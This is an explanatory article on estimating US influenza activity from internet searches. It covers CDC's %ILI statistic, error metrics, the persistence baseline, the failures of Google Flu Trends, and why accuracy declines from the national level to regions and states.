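# Estimating current flu activity from internet searches, and why accuracy falls from nation to region to state

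## What is a flu nowcast, and what is it checked against?

A flu nowcast is an estimate of how much flu-like illness a place has in the current week, made before the official figure for that week is available. Official figures come from doctors' reports, which take days to gather, but as soon as a week ends, Google can count how often people in Ohio typed "flu symptoms" during it. Researchers have tried to turn such counts into estimates of illness. These estimates are accurate for the United States as a whole, less accurate for groups of states and least accurate for single states, although states and localities make most of the decisions about controlling flu. Accuracy here means closeness to one particular government statistic, which has peculiarities of its own.

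### The official figure

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, does not count every case of flu. Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018) point out in *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* that many infected people have no symptoms or never see a doctor. Doctors also do not test everyone who comes. CDC instead tracks symptoms through ILINet, a network of about 4,000 outpatient providers across the country. Each week they report how many patients they saw and how many of those had influenza-like illness (ILI). CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance* defines ILI as a temperature of at least 100°F (37.8°C) together with a cough, a sore throat or both. Since the 2021–22 season, the definition has no longer excluded patients whose illness has a known cause other than flu, so a patient with a fever, a cough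 and confirmed COVID-19 now counts.

The statistic that nowcasters try to estimate is %ILI, the percentage of visits that are for ILI. For the week ending December 27, 2025, the providers first reported 206,056 ILI visits out of 2,412,639, or 8.5%. The headline figure in CDC's *Percentage of Visits for Influenza-Like-Illness Reported by ILINet 2025-2026 Season* was slightly lower, 8.2%, because CDC works out the percentage in each state first and then averages the states by population:

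$$\%ILI_{region} = \sum_{s \in region} \%ILI_s \times \frac{Pop_s}{Pop_{region}}$$

The weighting corrects for differences between states in how many providers take part relative to population, according to *FluView (ILINet)*, a data guide from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University. By national or regional %ILI, forecasters nearly always mean the weighted figure.

Because %ILI is a ratio, it can change for reasons unrelated to flu. In Thanksgiving week of 2025, ILI visits rose by 6%, but total visits fell by 14%, presumably because people put off routine appointments. The unweighted percentage rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but would have reached only about 2.6 if total visits had held steady. Fewer routine visits wouldn't increase the number of flu searches, so a nowcast based on searches will miss this jump unless it adjusts for the holiday separately.

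CDC publishes %ILI for the nation, for the ten regions of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS regions), and for the states. Region 1, for example, is New England, and Region 7 consists of Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska. Ordinary levels differ between regions, so CDC sets a baseline for each one, equal to the average %ILI in weeks with little flu plus two standard deviations. For 2025–26, the regional baselines ran from 2.0% in Region 7 to 4.5% in Region 2, which includes New York and New Jersey, and the national baseline was 3.1%. A reading of 3% would therefore be high in Region 7 but unremarkable in Region 2. ABC News reported in *Flu is surging across the US, fueled by shopping and holiday gatherings* (2026) that about 5% of visits nationally were for flu-like illness in the last week of November 2026.

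State figures are the newest of the three. According to Yang, Ning and Kou (2022), in *Use Internet Search Data to Accurately Track State-Level Influenza Epidemics*, CDC began publishing them for selected states in 2017 and for every state except Florida by late 2018. The study covers October 2014 to March 2020 and leaves Florida out for that reason. It includes the other 49 states and counts Washington DC and New York City separately, for a total of 51 places.

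### Late at first, and then revised

ILINet's week runs from Sunday to Saturday. Providers have until the following Tuesday afternoon to report, and CDC normally publishes the figures that Friday. For example, CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) for the week ending November 14 came out on November 20, six days after the last patients of that week saw a doctor and twelve days after the first. This is why descriptions of the lag range from one week to two. Holidays lengthen the lag, so CDC released the next week's figures on Monday, November 30, after Thanksgiving.

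The first figure is also incomplete, since some providers report late. When CDC republished the table for the 2025–26 season seven weeks later, the week ending December 27 had gained about 126,000 visits, and its %ILI had risen from 8.2 to 8.3. National revisions are often that small, but regional ones can be much larger. For Region 2 in the third week of 2015, CDC first reported 6.2%, then 5.6% a week later and finally 5.0%, according to *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting*. The first figure was almost a quarter higher than the final one. *Forecasting dengue and influenza incidences using a sparse representation of Google trends* reports that revisions can reach 25% in either direction and continue for 40 weeks.

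### Nowcasting and forecasting

On the evening of Saturday, November 21, 2026, the newest official figure covers the week to November 14, but the search data already run to November 21. An estimate for the week that has just ended is a nowcast, and an estimate for any later week is a forecast. In CDC's report of November 30, forecasts from FluSight, the agency's yearly collaboration among many teams, put new hospital admissions for flu between 10,900 and 41,400 for the week ending December 12. A nowcast is uncertain for a different reason, because the illness has already happened but the official figure has not yet been published.

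A nowcast can also be the starting point for a forecast. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, tested this with Google Flu Trends, Google's search-based flu estimates, which were discontinued in 2015. They corrected the estimates with recent ILINet data and gave the result to a standard time-series model as one extra week of observation. This reduced the average squared error of the model's forecasts for one to four weeks ahead by about a fifth. Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky (2019), in *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts*, also found a gain but judged it limited.

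### What searches could add

A person with a fever may search for "flu duration" that evening and see a doctor two days later, or not at all. Most infections are too mild to need medical attention, so searches could in principle reflect illness earlier than ILINet and include people it misses. However, Kandula and Shaman note that it is unknown how the severity of an illness relates to the chance of a search. Healthy people also look up flu when it is in the news. The more dependable advantage is that search data are ready about a week before clinic data, and this would be true even if everyone searched on the day of their appointment.

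Most researchers get their search data from Google Trends, a public website that provides an index rather than raw counts. Google samples searches and divides the number for a query by the total for the same place and period. It then scales the results from 0 to 100, where 100 is the highest value in the period the user chose. If "flu symptoms" made up 2 in 10,000 searches in the peak week and 1 in 10,000 this week, this week's index would be 50. The index therefore tracks a query's share of searches over time in one place, and the same value in Texas and Vermont does not imply the same number of searches. A zero means there were too few searches to report, which is a frequent problem in small states.

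### Measuring the error

Write $y_t$ for the official %ILI in week $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ for the estimate and $T$ for the number of weeks. The two usual measures of error are the mean squared error (MSE) and the mean absolute error (MAE):

$$MSE = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat{y}_t - y_t)^2 \qquad MAE = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|\hat{y}_t - y_t|$$

MAE is the easier one to read. An MAE of 0.5 means that the estimate was off by half a percentage point on average. MSE punishes large misses much harder, since one miss of 4 points adds as much to it as sixteen misses of 1 point. Many papers also give the Pearson correlation between the estimates and the official figures, which is 1 when the two lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation:

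$$r = \frac{\sum_t (\hat{y}_t - \bar{\hat{y}})(y_t - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{y}_t - \bar{\hat{y}})^2 \, \sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The bars stand for averages over the period. Because the formula subtracts each series' own average, an estimate that is too high by the same amount every week gets the same score as it would without that error.

The table below illustrates this with the five weeks around the 2025–26 peak. The official values are the revised ones that CDC had published by week 6 of 2026. The third column is an invented estimate that is always 3 points too high, and the fourth repeats the previous week's official figure.

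| Week ending | Official %ILI | Invented estimate | Previous week's figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 13, 2025 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| December 20, 2025 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 4.1 |
| December 27, 2025 | 8.3 | 11.3 | 6.0 |
| January 3, 2026 | 7.2 | 10.2 | 8.3 |
| January 10, 2026 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 7.2 |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| MAE | | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| MSE | | 9.0 | 2.9 |

The invented estimate has a perfect correlation and finds the peak in the right week. But it puts flu-like illness at one visit in nine, when the true figure was one in twelve, and its MSE is about three times that of a method that uses no modelling. That ratio is the relative MSE, a method's MSE divided by the MSE of a stated baseline. A value below 1 means the method has a smaller error than the baseline. Relative MSE makes places easier to compare, because raw MSE tends to be larger where %ILI varies more.

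Real estimates can behave like the invented one. In the 2014–15 season, averaged over the states that Yang and colleagues compared, Google Flu Trends had a slightly higher correlation with official %ILI than the previous week's %ILI had (0.90 against 0.89), but its MSE was more than three times as large. A paper that reports only correlations therefore omits most of what a health department would want to know.

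### The persistence baseline

The persistence baseline, which many papers call the naive method, repeats last week's published number as this week's estimate. It is a serious competitor because flu seldom changes much in a week. Of the 19 week-to-week changes in CDC's national figures between early October and mid-February of the 2025–26 season, 13 were half a point or less. Last week's number also reflects everything peculiar to a place, including its usual level and the mix of clinics that report there, while a model based on searches has to learn these from data.

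Persistence is always a week behind when flu activity changes quickly. The other six changes, all between early December and mid-January, account for about 95% of the total squared error persistence would have made over those 19 weeks. A nowcast therefore has a few weeks a year in which it can improve on persistence, and any noise it adds during the many quiet weeks will increase its error.

Yang and colleagues write that few existing methods could outperform persistence for single states. One of the models they tried estimates each state's %ILI from the previous week's figures for all the states together, whereas persistence uses only that state's own figure. The model's average MSE over 2014–2020 was 1.56, against 0.47 for persistence. A likely reason is that the model had to fit dozens of coefficients for each state from only two years of weekly data, while persistence has nothing to fit.

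### Only what was known on the day

Almost all of these comparisons are retrospective. Researchers work out what their method would have estimated each week in past seasons. For the test to be meaningful, the method must use only information that was available on the day of each estimate. It must learn from earlier weeks alone, and ideally the queries should also be chosen without hindsight. It must also use the flu figures as they stood that day, before later revisions. In January 2015, for example, a nowcaster looking up the previous week's figure for Region 2 would have found 6.2%, which was later revised to 5.0%. Giving the method the final figure makes the task easier than it was at the time.

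How much easier it is depends on the place. Kandula and Shaman compared first-published with final %ILI over five seasons between 2009 and 2015, excluding 2012–13, when Google Flu Trends was badly wrong. For the nation, the first-published figure estimated the final one with an MSE of 0.03, or a typical miss of about 0.2 percentage points. For Region 9, which includes California and Arizona, the MSE was 0.68, or about 0.8 points. In such a region, even the persistence baseline is much less accurate in real time than it appears when calculated later from final data.

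Researchers can run the fair version of the test for the nation and the regions, because archives such as Delphi's hold the figures as they stood on past dates. They can't do this for the states in those years, because CDC was not yet publishing state figures for most of the period, so no first-published versions exist. *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States leveraging Internet-based data* (Lu and colleagues, 2019) lists this as a caveat to its results. Yang and colleagues gave their model only the ILINet figures up to the previous week, but they downloaded all of those figures in March 2020, after most of the revisions. The cleaner data help both their model and the persistence baseline, so the absolute errors in such studies are probably lower than they would be in real-time use. It is hard to say whether the relative MSE is too low or too high.

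## How did Google Flu Trends turn searches into estimates, and what went wrong?

Researchers had linked searches to flu before Google did. Google did not share its search counts with outsiders, so for a study published in 2006, Gunther Eysenbach bought a Google advertisement triggered by flu-related searches and used its statistics. The searches correlated with Canadian flu cases in the following week, as Eysenbach (2009) recounts in *Infodemiology and Infoveillance*. In 2008, *Using Internet Searches for Influenza Surveillance*, by Polgreen, Chen and colleagues, used four years of Yahoo searches to predict rises in positive flu cultures one to three weeks ahead.

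These studies started from search terms that obviously concerned flu. Google had the full logs, and its engineers used the data to choose the terms. The result was Google Flu Trends, which published estimates for the United States from November 2008 to August 2015.

### Choosing 45 queries out of 50 million

*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes the original method. The researchers took 50 million of the most common queries in the United States, on all subjects, and counted weekly searches for each one in every state from 2003 to 2008. They divided each count by the total number of searches in that state and week to get the query fraction. They counted queries with different wording separately, such as "flu indications" and "indications of the flu".

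Each candidate then had to estimate %ILI on its own. CDC at the time published figures for nine regions during the flu season, which gave 128 usable weeks per region between September 2003 and March 2007. For every query and region, the team fitted a regression to three quarters of the weeks and correlated its estimates with the official figures in the remaining quarter. They did this four times, so that each quarter served once as the test. Nine regions with four tests each gave 36 correlations per query, which the team averaged after applying Fisher's transformation to each correlation $r$:

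$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The transformation stretches the scale near 1, where the good candidates have similar correlations, so a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 counts about as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.72.

The team ranked the queries by this average. To decide how many to keep, they added up the query fractions of the top 1, the top 2 and so on, and checked how well each sum matched %ILI in weeks left out of the fitting. The sum of the top 45 matched best. The team classified all 45 as related to flu: 11 concerned its complications, 8 concerned cold and flu remedies, and the rest were mostly about symptoms, medicines and related diseases. Of the next 55 queries, 19 had nothing to do with flu, including some about high school basketball. Adding number 81, "oscar nominations", made the estimates sharply worse.

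### One equation for every place

The 45 query fractions, added together, gave a single number $Q$, the share of a place's searches that were flu-related. The model estimated $P$, the share of doctor visits that were for ILI, from that number alone:

$$\text{logit}(P) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \, \text{logit}(Q) + \varepsilon \qquad \text{where} \quad \text{logit}(P) = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Here $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are constants fitted to past data, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The quantity $P/(1-P)$ is the odds of an ILI visit, and using its logarithm keeps every estimate between 0 and 100%. Suppose $\beta_1$ is 1 and %ILI is 2%, or odds of 1:49. If the odds of a flu-related search doubled, the odds of an ILI visit would also double to 2:49, and the estimate would rise to 3.9%.

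Because the equation uses only the sum, no query has its own weight. A common query moves the estimate more than a rare one, whether or not it is a better guide to flu. The equation also doesn't use last week's official figure. Once the team had set the two constants, CDC's data no longer affected the estimates until somebody rebuilt the model.

The team fitted the constants to 1,152 data points from all nine regions combined. They could then estimate %ILI for any region by inserting that region's own $Q$. They could not fit a model for each state, because CDC published no state %ILI. Instead, they used the regional equation with the state's $Q$, which assumes that a given share of flu searches means the same %ILI in Utah as in New England. They checked this only in Utah, because its health department supplied its own figures. Over 42 weeks that the team had not used to build the model, the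 correlation was 0.90 for Utah and averaged 0.97 for the nine regions.

These were impressive results for an equation with one variable. But the team had used correlation to score the queries, to decide to use 45 of them, and to check the final model, and correlation can be high even when estimates are consistently too high or too low.

### The first wave of the 2009 pandemic

In the spring of 2009, outside the usual flu season, a new H1N1 virus widely known as swine flu spread from Mexico to the United States. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) reports that national %ILI reached 2.7% in the first wave, while the highest Google Flu Trends estimate was 1.5%. Added up over the weeks of the wave, %ILI exceeded its normal level for the time of year by 10.3 percentage points in the clinic data but by only 0.3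 in the search estimates, which therefore showed almost no sign of the epidemic.

The correlation for this wave depends on which weeks are included. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, a study by Google and CDC staff, calculated it as 0.29. For the same model, Olson and colleagues' figures imply about 0.95. Cook and colleagues left out two weeks around the start of May because of enormous media attention, and Olson and colleagues kept them in. National %ILI peaked in one of those two weeks, so they probably account for most of the difference. With or without those weeks, the estimates were far too low.

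The choice of queries seems to have been the main problem. Queries about complications of flu and their symptoms made up 48% of the search volume in the original model, and during the pandemic people searched for bronchitis and pneumonia much less than the official %ILI would have suggested. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked %ILI closely. Cook and colleagues add that people may use different words when they fall ill in summer, and that in the first weeks of the pandemic people with mild illness were more willing to see a doctor, which would raise %ILI even if infections did not increase.

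Google replaced the model on September 24, 2009. The new version used about 160 queries, only 11 of them from the old one. Queries about flu symptoms rose from 8% to 69% of the volume. The new model's estimates had a correlation of 0.945 with %ILI in the first wave, but the engineers had used data from that wave to build the model. The autumn wave was a better test. Official %ILI peaked at 7.7%, and the new model's estimate peaked at 7.1% in the same week.

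### The winter of 2012–13

The 2009 model then ran without an update for almost four years. Google had planned to update it every year, but its engineers saw no need because it was performing well. Their paper, *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013), reports an average error of 0.30 percentage points in the national estimates from 2008 until the 2012–13 season.

In the week beginning January 13, 2013, Google Flu Trends estimated national %ILI at 10.56%, while CDC reported 4.52%. Olson and colleagues calculated that, over the whole season, the search estimates exceeded the normal seasonal level by 2.7 times as much as the clinic data did. The estimates also peaked three weeks late. Even so, their squared correlation with official %ILI that season was 0.90.

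After the season, Copeland and colleagues reran the worst weeks with other models. One used the existing method but was trained on data up to 2012. Another was an elastic net, a regression that gives each query its own weight and shrinks the weights to limit overfitting. The table compares some of their figures with the persistence baseline.

| Week beginning | Official %ILI | Google Flu Trends | Same method, retrained | Elastic net | Previous week's official figure |
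| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 30, 2012 | 4.65 | 8.62 | 6.38 | 5.15 | 6.07 |
| January 6, 2013 | 4.33 | 10.11 | 7.62 | 6.20 | 4.65 |
| January 13, 2013 | 4.52 | 10.56 | 8.21 | 5.82 | 4.33 |
| January 20, 2013 | 4.22 | 9.41 | 7.44 | 5.39 | 4.52 |
| MAE | | 5.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Retraining alone would have removed about two fifths of the error, and the elastic net would have removed more than three quarters. Persistence would still have been more accurate than either. The comparison somewhat favors persistence, because official %ILI barely changed after the first of these weeks and the table uses revised figures. But a health department that simply reused CDC's last report would have been within about half a percentage point on average, while Google's published estimate was off by more than five.

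### Explanations for the errors

Google's original selection process chose from 50 million candidate queries using only four winters of data, so some were bound to match %ILI merely because people type them in winter. Google tested the queries in nine regions to prevent this. That made random matches less likely, but winter comes to all nine regions at once, so a purely seasonal query could pass every test. Stopping at 45 queries excluded those about basketball and the Oscars, but a query about bronchitis could also follow the flu season for years without following flu. Seasonal matches explain the 2009 failure well, because flu arrived out of season that year. They are a weaker explanation for 2012–13, when the epidemic came in winter as usual, if early, and Google estimated it with queries mostly about flu symptoms.

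Copeland and colleagues at Google hypothesised that the estimates were wrong in 2012–13 because heavy news coverage had worried people into searching about flu whether or not they were ill. They had seen a similar effect on a small scale in 2008, when the *New York Times* printed one of the model's queries and searches for it rose immediately. Google kept the list of queries secret for this reason. The system had detectors to remove sudden spikes, on the assumption that a burst of news-driven searching lasts three to seven days. In 2012–13 searches stayed high for much of the season, and the detectors did not remove them.

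News coverage may explain some of the overestimation, but it can't explain all of it. In *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014), Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues noted that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In the first week of 2012 the estimate was already about 65% above CDC's figure, but few people noticed because there was little flu and the gap was only about one percentage point. They also found that Google's chart of news coverage against errors appeared to contain no news data before 2010. It therefore left out the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the 2009 pandemic, when coverage was intense but the 2009 model's estimates were relatively good.

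Lazer and colleagues suspected that Google's changes to its search engine were partly responsible for the errors. In June 2011 Google began to suggest related searches, and in February 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. Features like these can lead one sick person to make several flu-related searches instead of one. The extra searches would raise the model's estimate of illness, because the model was still based on the relation between searching and illness as of 2009.

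The timing fits, and so do the estimates from the retrained model in the table. That model was trained on data up to 2012, and its estimates were on average 2.3 points lower than the published ones, as one would expect if search behaviour had already changed before that winter. They were still 3.0 points too high, which the news or some further change might explain. Outsiders could not investigate much further without the list of queries. Even the published estimates were hard to use, because Lazer and colleagues found that a file labelled as the 2009 model's results for earlier years actually contained the 2008 model's.

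### Correcting the estimates with official data

Whatever made the estimates too high, they stayed too high for months, and CDC's reports showed this every week. Google Flu Trends made no use of that information. Lazer and colleagues tried a simple correction on the 2013–14 season. With $y_t$ for official %ILI and $g_t$ for Google's estimate, their model was

$$y_t = \alpha + \beta_1 g_t + \beta_2 y_{t-2} + \beta_3 (g_{t-2} - y_{t-2}) + \beta_4 (g_{t-3} - y_{t-3}) + s_t$$

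where $s_t$ is an adjustment for the week of the year. The two terms in brackets are Google's errors two and three weeks earlier. If Google was 3 points too high two weeks ago, a negative $\beta_3$ pulls this week's estimate down. Over 30 weeks, the national MAE was 0.085 for this model, 0.211 for Google Flu Trends and 0.233 for a model with past official figures and the season but no searches. Thirty weeks are too few to establish a difference for the nation, but over the ten HHS regions the improvement was statistically significant.

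Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, asked how much the search estimates add to a model that already uses past flu levels. Their baseline was a standard time-series model that projected national %ILI from its recent values. For January 2010 to September 2013, they compared it with the same model plus Google's estimate for the current week. Each week they refitted both models to a short window of recent weeks and then estimated the following week, so the test was out of sample.

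Adding the search estimates reduced the MAE by 16.0% with a window of 32 weeks, 21.3% with 16 weeks and 52.7% with 4 weeks. The 52.7% reduction is the least impressive because the model without searches was poor when it used only four weeks of past flu levels, which left more room for improvement. Its median error was 0.137 points, compared with 0.095 for the 32-week version. Adding searches to the 32-week version lowered the median error from 0.095 to 0.067.

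The gain is notable because the period includes the winter of 2012–13. An estimate twice the true value can still be useful to a model that re-estimates every week how Google's numbers relate to CDC's. However, Preis and Moat used revised %ILI, which made the task easier for both of their models.

Kandula and Shaman avoided that problem by using the figures as CDC first published them. They corrected Google's estimates with a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. Its inputs were the latest three weeks of official %ILI and four weeks of Google's estimates, including the current one. The correction cut the MSE of Google's estimates by 44%, from 0.382 to 0.215, across the nation and the ten regions in four seasons, leaving out 2012–13. A forecast for the same weeks from official data alone had an MSE of 0.301.

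In 2012–13, correcting Google Flu Trends with recent official figures reduced its mean squared error (MSE) from 5.75 to 0.62, but a forecast without search data had an MSE of 0.43. Official figures can stop a bad search signal from ruining an estimate, though in such a season the forecast would still have been slightly more accurate without the searches.

### Was the service judged fairly?

Kandula and Shaman think critics held Google Flu Trends to "goals it was not designed to meet". Its developers, Ginsberg and colleagues, offered it in 2009 as a supplement to clinic surveillance, not a replacement, and warned that panic among healthy people could inflate its estimates. Most critics nevertheless tested how well it could reproduce CDC's final figures by itself. Excluding 2012–13, the mean squared error of Google's estimates was about 2.5 times that of CDC's first published figures, which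 is a respectable result for estimates made without any recent clinic data.

The defence is stronger for the search data than for Google's service, because Google published a percentage meant for direct comparison with CDC's and did not publish the correction that would have made it a useful supplement. The estimates also did not do well by Google's own standard. Copeland and colleagues wrote that the main goals were to get the start and peak of the season right, and that the number of cases was generally secondary. In 2012–13, by Olson and colleagues' measure, the search estimates put the start of the national epidemic eight weeks too early and the peak three weeks too late.

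Google revised the model twice more. Copeland and colleagues announced that the 2013–14 model would damp the effect of news coverage and use an elastic net. In a later Google post, *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (2014), Stefansen wrote that the model launched that season was retrained but still used the original method, so it is unclear how much of the plan Google carried out. The estimates came down but were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and the national peak was about 30% above CDC's.

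The 2014–15 model was the first to take in official data during the season, as critics had recommended. Kandula and Shaman found no marked improvement. Its average MSE across the nation and the regions was 0.34, compared with 0.29 the year before. Google used this approach for only one season, which is little evidence to judge it by.

On August 20, 2015, Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* that it would stop publishing its estimates, but gave no reason. It would instead supply search data to CDC and to research groups at Columbia University and at Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard, which could build their own models. Kandula and Shaman, of Columbia, report that their search-based nowcasts had no large errors in 2017–18 or 2018–19, although both seasons had unusually large and long outbreaks.

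## How much accuracy is lost from nation to region to state?

Google Flu Trends published estimates for the nation, the HHS regions and the states, apparently using much the same method at each level. It did not correct a state's estimate with data from neighbouring states or the state's region. Its record is therefore useful for measuring how much accuracy such a method loses as places get smaller. The most direct comparison is between regions and states in 2014–15, the last full season before Google closed the service.

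### One season at two levels

In *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data*, Ning, Yang and Kou (2019) tested the service in the ten HHS regions. Yang and colleagues, the same three statisticians, later tested it in their 51 places, nearly all of them states. The table gives the averages over all places at each level.

| 2014–15 season | Google Flu Trends | Persistence baseline | Ratio |
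| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regions: MSE | 0.362 | 0.400 | 0.91 |
| Regions: MAE | 0.368 | 0.372 | 0.99 |
| Regions: correlation | 0.947 | 0.908 | |
| States: MSE | 2.186 | 0.665 | 3.29 |
| States: MAE | 0.944 | 0.435 | 2.17 |
| States: correlation | 0.904 | 0.885 | |

In the regions, Google Flu Trends was slightly more accurate than persistence, which repeats last week's official figure. In the states, its mean squared error was more than three times that of persistence, and its estimates were off by nearly one percentage point on average.

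The two tests differ slightly. Both run from week 40 to week 20, or early October to mid-May, although the state test seems to start a week later. Florida contributes to the figures for Region 4 but is missing from the state test, which counts New York City as a separate place. The researchers also downloaded the official figures at different times, so the two sets may contain different revisions. These differences are too small to explain a change in relative MSE from 0.9 to 3.3. In a subset of 37 states, the ratio was still 2.4.

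The state average overstates the loss in a typical place. Google Flu Trends had an MSE of 25.9 in Washington DC and 15.3 in Hawaii, which together account for 37% of its total across all 51 places. Without them, the averages would be 1.43 for Google Flu Trends and 0.58 for persistence, a ratio of 2.5. The median MSE across places was 0.97 for Google Flu Trends and 0.46 for persistence.

Still, the service was more accurate than persistence in only seven of the 51 places: Georgia, Indiana, Minnesota, Missouri, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Texas. Several of these are large, but persistence was more accurate in California and Illinois, which are also large.

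The regional result comes from 2014–15, an unusually good season for Google Flu Trends. Based on figures from Ning and colleagues, its relative MSE in the regions was 3.2 in 2010–11, 5.6 in 2011–12, 17.9 in 2012–13 and 1.7 in 2013–14. It fell below 1 only in 2014–15, which was also the only season in which Google updated the model with official data during the season. In an ordinary year, the service would probably have been less accurate than persistence at both levels. Most entries in the 2015–16 FluSight exercise also did worse than persistence in the regions.

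### Separating a harder target from a worse method

Google Flu Trends had an MSE six times as large in the states as in the regions. State %ILI is harder to estimate by any method, so this doesn't mean the method itself was six times worse. A region's %ILI is an average over its states, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. For example, if two states of equal population have %ILI of 2 and 4, and a method estimates 1 and 5, it is wrong by one point in each state but correctly estimates their average as 3.

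The persistence baseline gives a rough measure of how much harder the target became, because its MSE also rose, from 0.400 to 0.665. The sixfold increase can then be split into two factors:

$$\frac{2.186}{0.362} \approx \frac{0.665}{0.400} \times \frac{3.29}{0.905} \approx 1.7 \times 3.6$$

The first factor is the increase in persistence's own error. The second, the increase in Google Flu Trends' error relative to persistence, is the better measure of lost skill. A method that kept its skill would have had a relative MSE of about 0.9 in the states too, which corresponds to an MSE of about 0.60. That was achievable, since ARGOX, the model Yang and colleagues built to pool data from several levels, had a state MSE of 0.488 that season.

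Relative MSE can be misleading when comparing states. Where %ILI barely changes from week to week, persistence is so accurate that even a moderate error produces an enormous ratio. In New Hampshire, the MSE of Google Flu Trends was 21 times that of persistence, but the average miss was 0.8 points. In Alabama the ratio was only 1.6, but the average miss was larger, at 1.8 points. The ratio also covers a whole season, so it does not show whether the errors came at the peak, when they would matter most.

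The persistence baseline for the states also used official figures that Google probably lacked. In 2014–15 a state health department could have used its own figures from the previous week, but an outside forecaster could not have looked them up. In the regions, official data were available for both Google's estimates and the baseline. Some of the skill lost from region to state may therefore come from missing official figures rather than poorer search data.

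A method that doesn't use searches can also lose its skill when applied to states instead of regions. In the same two studies, one model estimates each place's %ILI from the previous week's figures for all the places. Its relative MSE in 2014–15 was 0.84 in the ten regions and 2.4 in the states, where it had far more coefficients to fit.

### The right shape at the wrong level

Despite its large errors, Google Flu Trends had a higher average correlation with state %ILI than persistence did. In Yang and colleagues' results for individual places, it had the higher correlation in 34 of the 51 places, but the lower MSE in only seven. In the other 27 of those 34, it followed the rise and fall of the epidemic better than last week's figure did, but was further from the official number.

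Kentucky is an extreme case. Google Flu Trends had a higher correlation there than persistence did (0.964 compared with 0.910), but its estimates were wrong by almost two percentage points on average. Its MSE was 7.6, compared with 0.14 for persistence.

Correlation allows this because it ignores a wrong scale as well as a constant error. Suppose the estimate is always $\hat{y}_t = a + b\,y_t$, with $b$ positive. Its correlation with the official figure is exactly 1, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$, but its mean squared error is

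$$MSE = \left(a + (b-1)\bar{y}\right)^2 + (b-1)^2\sigma^2$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average official %ILI and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If a state averages 2% with a standard deviation of 1 point, an estimate that always doubles the true figure has a perfect correlation and an MSE of 5.

This suggests that much of the problem lay in converting searches into %ILI. The original model used the same equation for every place. Google never published its later method for states, but if that method still used a relation learned from larger areas, its estimates would be at the wrong level in states where people search more, or clinics report differently, than in those areas. Such an error should be fairly easy to correct with a model that learns from the state's own official figures.

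### Training on state figures

Kandula, Hsu and Shaman (2017) could test this in *Subregional Nowcasts of Seasonal Influenza Using Search Trends* because CDC gave them unpublished state figures. They made nowcasts for all 50 states over six seasons, from 2005–06 to 2010–11. Their search data came from a Google service for researchers, which uses a sample of 10–15% of all searches to estimate how likely a search is to be for a given term.

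Most of their models were random forests. These used the current week's searches and a forecast of official %ILI one week ahead, which a standard time-series model made from past values. The researchers trained some forests on regional %ILI and others on state %ILI, and varied whether the searches and past official figures came from the state or its region. Two simpler models used the time-series forecast alone.

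The table shows medians over the 300 combinations of state and season. RMSE is the square root of MSE and is in percentage points.

| Trained on | Searches from | Past %ILI from | Correlation | RMSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Region | State | Region | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Region | Region | Region | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Region | None | Region | 0.83 | 1.06 |
| State | State | Region | 0.80 | 0.86 |
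| State | Region | Region | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| State | State | State | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| State | None | State | 0.56 | 1.07 |
| Google Flu Trends | | | 0.89 | 0.93 |

With the same state searches and regional history, training on state figures reduced the median RMSE from 0.99 to 0.86 but also lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.80. The estimates were therefore closer to the right level but did not follow the shape of the epidemic any better. Kandula and colleagues also found that these models largely removed the regional models' bias.

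The state's own searches were no better than its region's for estimating flu activity. In the models trained on regional data, replacing state searches with regional ones changed the RMSE from 0.99 to 0.97, a difference that was not statistically significant. Leaving out searches and using the region's time-series forecast raised the RMSE to 1.06. The researchers were uncertain about the overall effect of leaving out searches because another measure, the average percentage error, improved.

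Estimates were generally more accurate for larger states. For the model trained on regional data with state searches, the median correlation was 0.91 in the 12 states with at least 7.5 million people and 0.79 in the 14 with fewer than 2 million. The RMSE was 0.87 in the largest states and 1.06 in the smallest, but it was highest, at 1.21, in states with 2 to 5 million people.

Google Flu Trends has the highest correlation here and a lower RMSE than any model trained on regional figures, but the comparison favors it. The service started in November 2008, so Google must have calculated its estimates for the first three seasons afterwards, with models built partly on data from those years. Kandula and colleagues limited their own models to data from earlier weeks, though they had only the final, revised state figures.

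They also did not test persistence. The closest model they tested, a time-series model of each state's own %ILI, had a median correlation of only 0.56, whereas persistence averaged 0.885 in the states in 2014–15. The seasons differ, but the gap is so large that the time-series model was probably a weak benchmark, and beating it is not good evidence that a nowcast would have beaten last week's figure.

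### The nation, a region and a city

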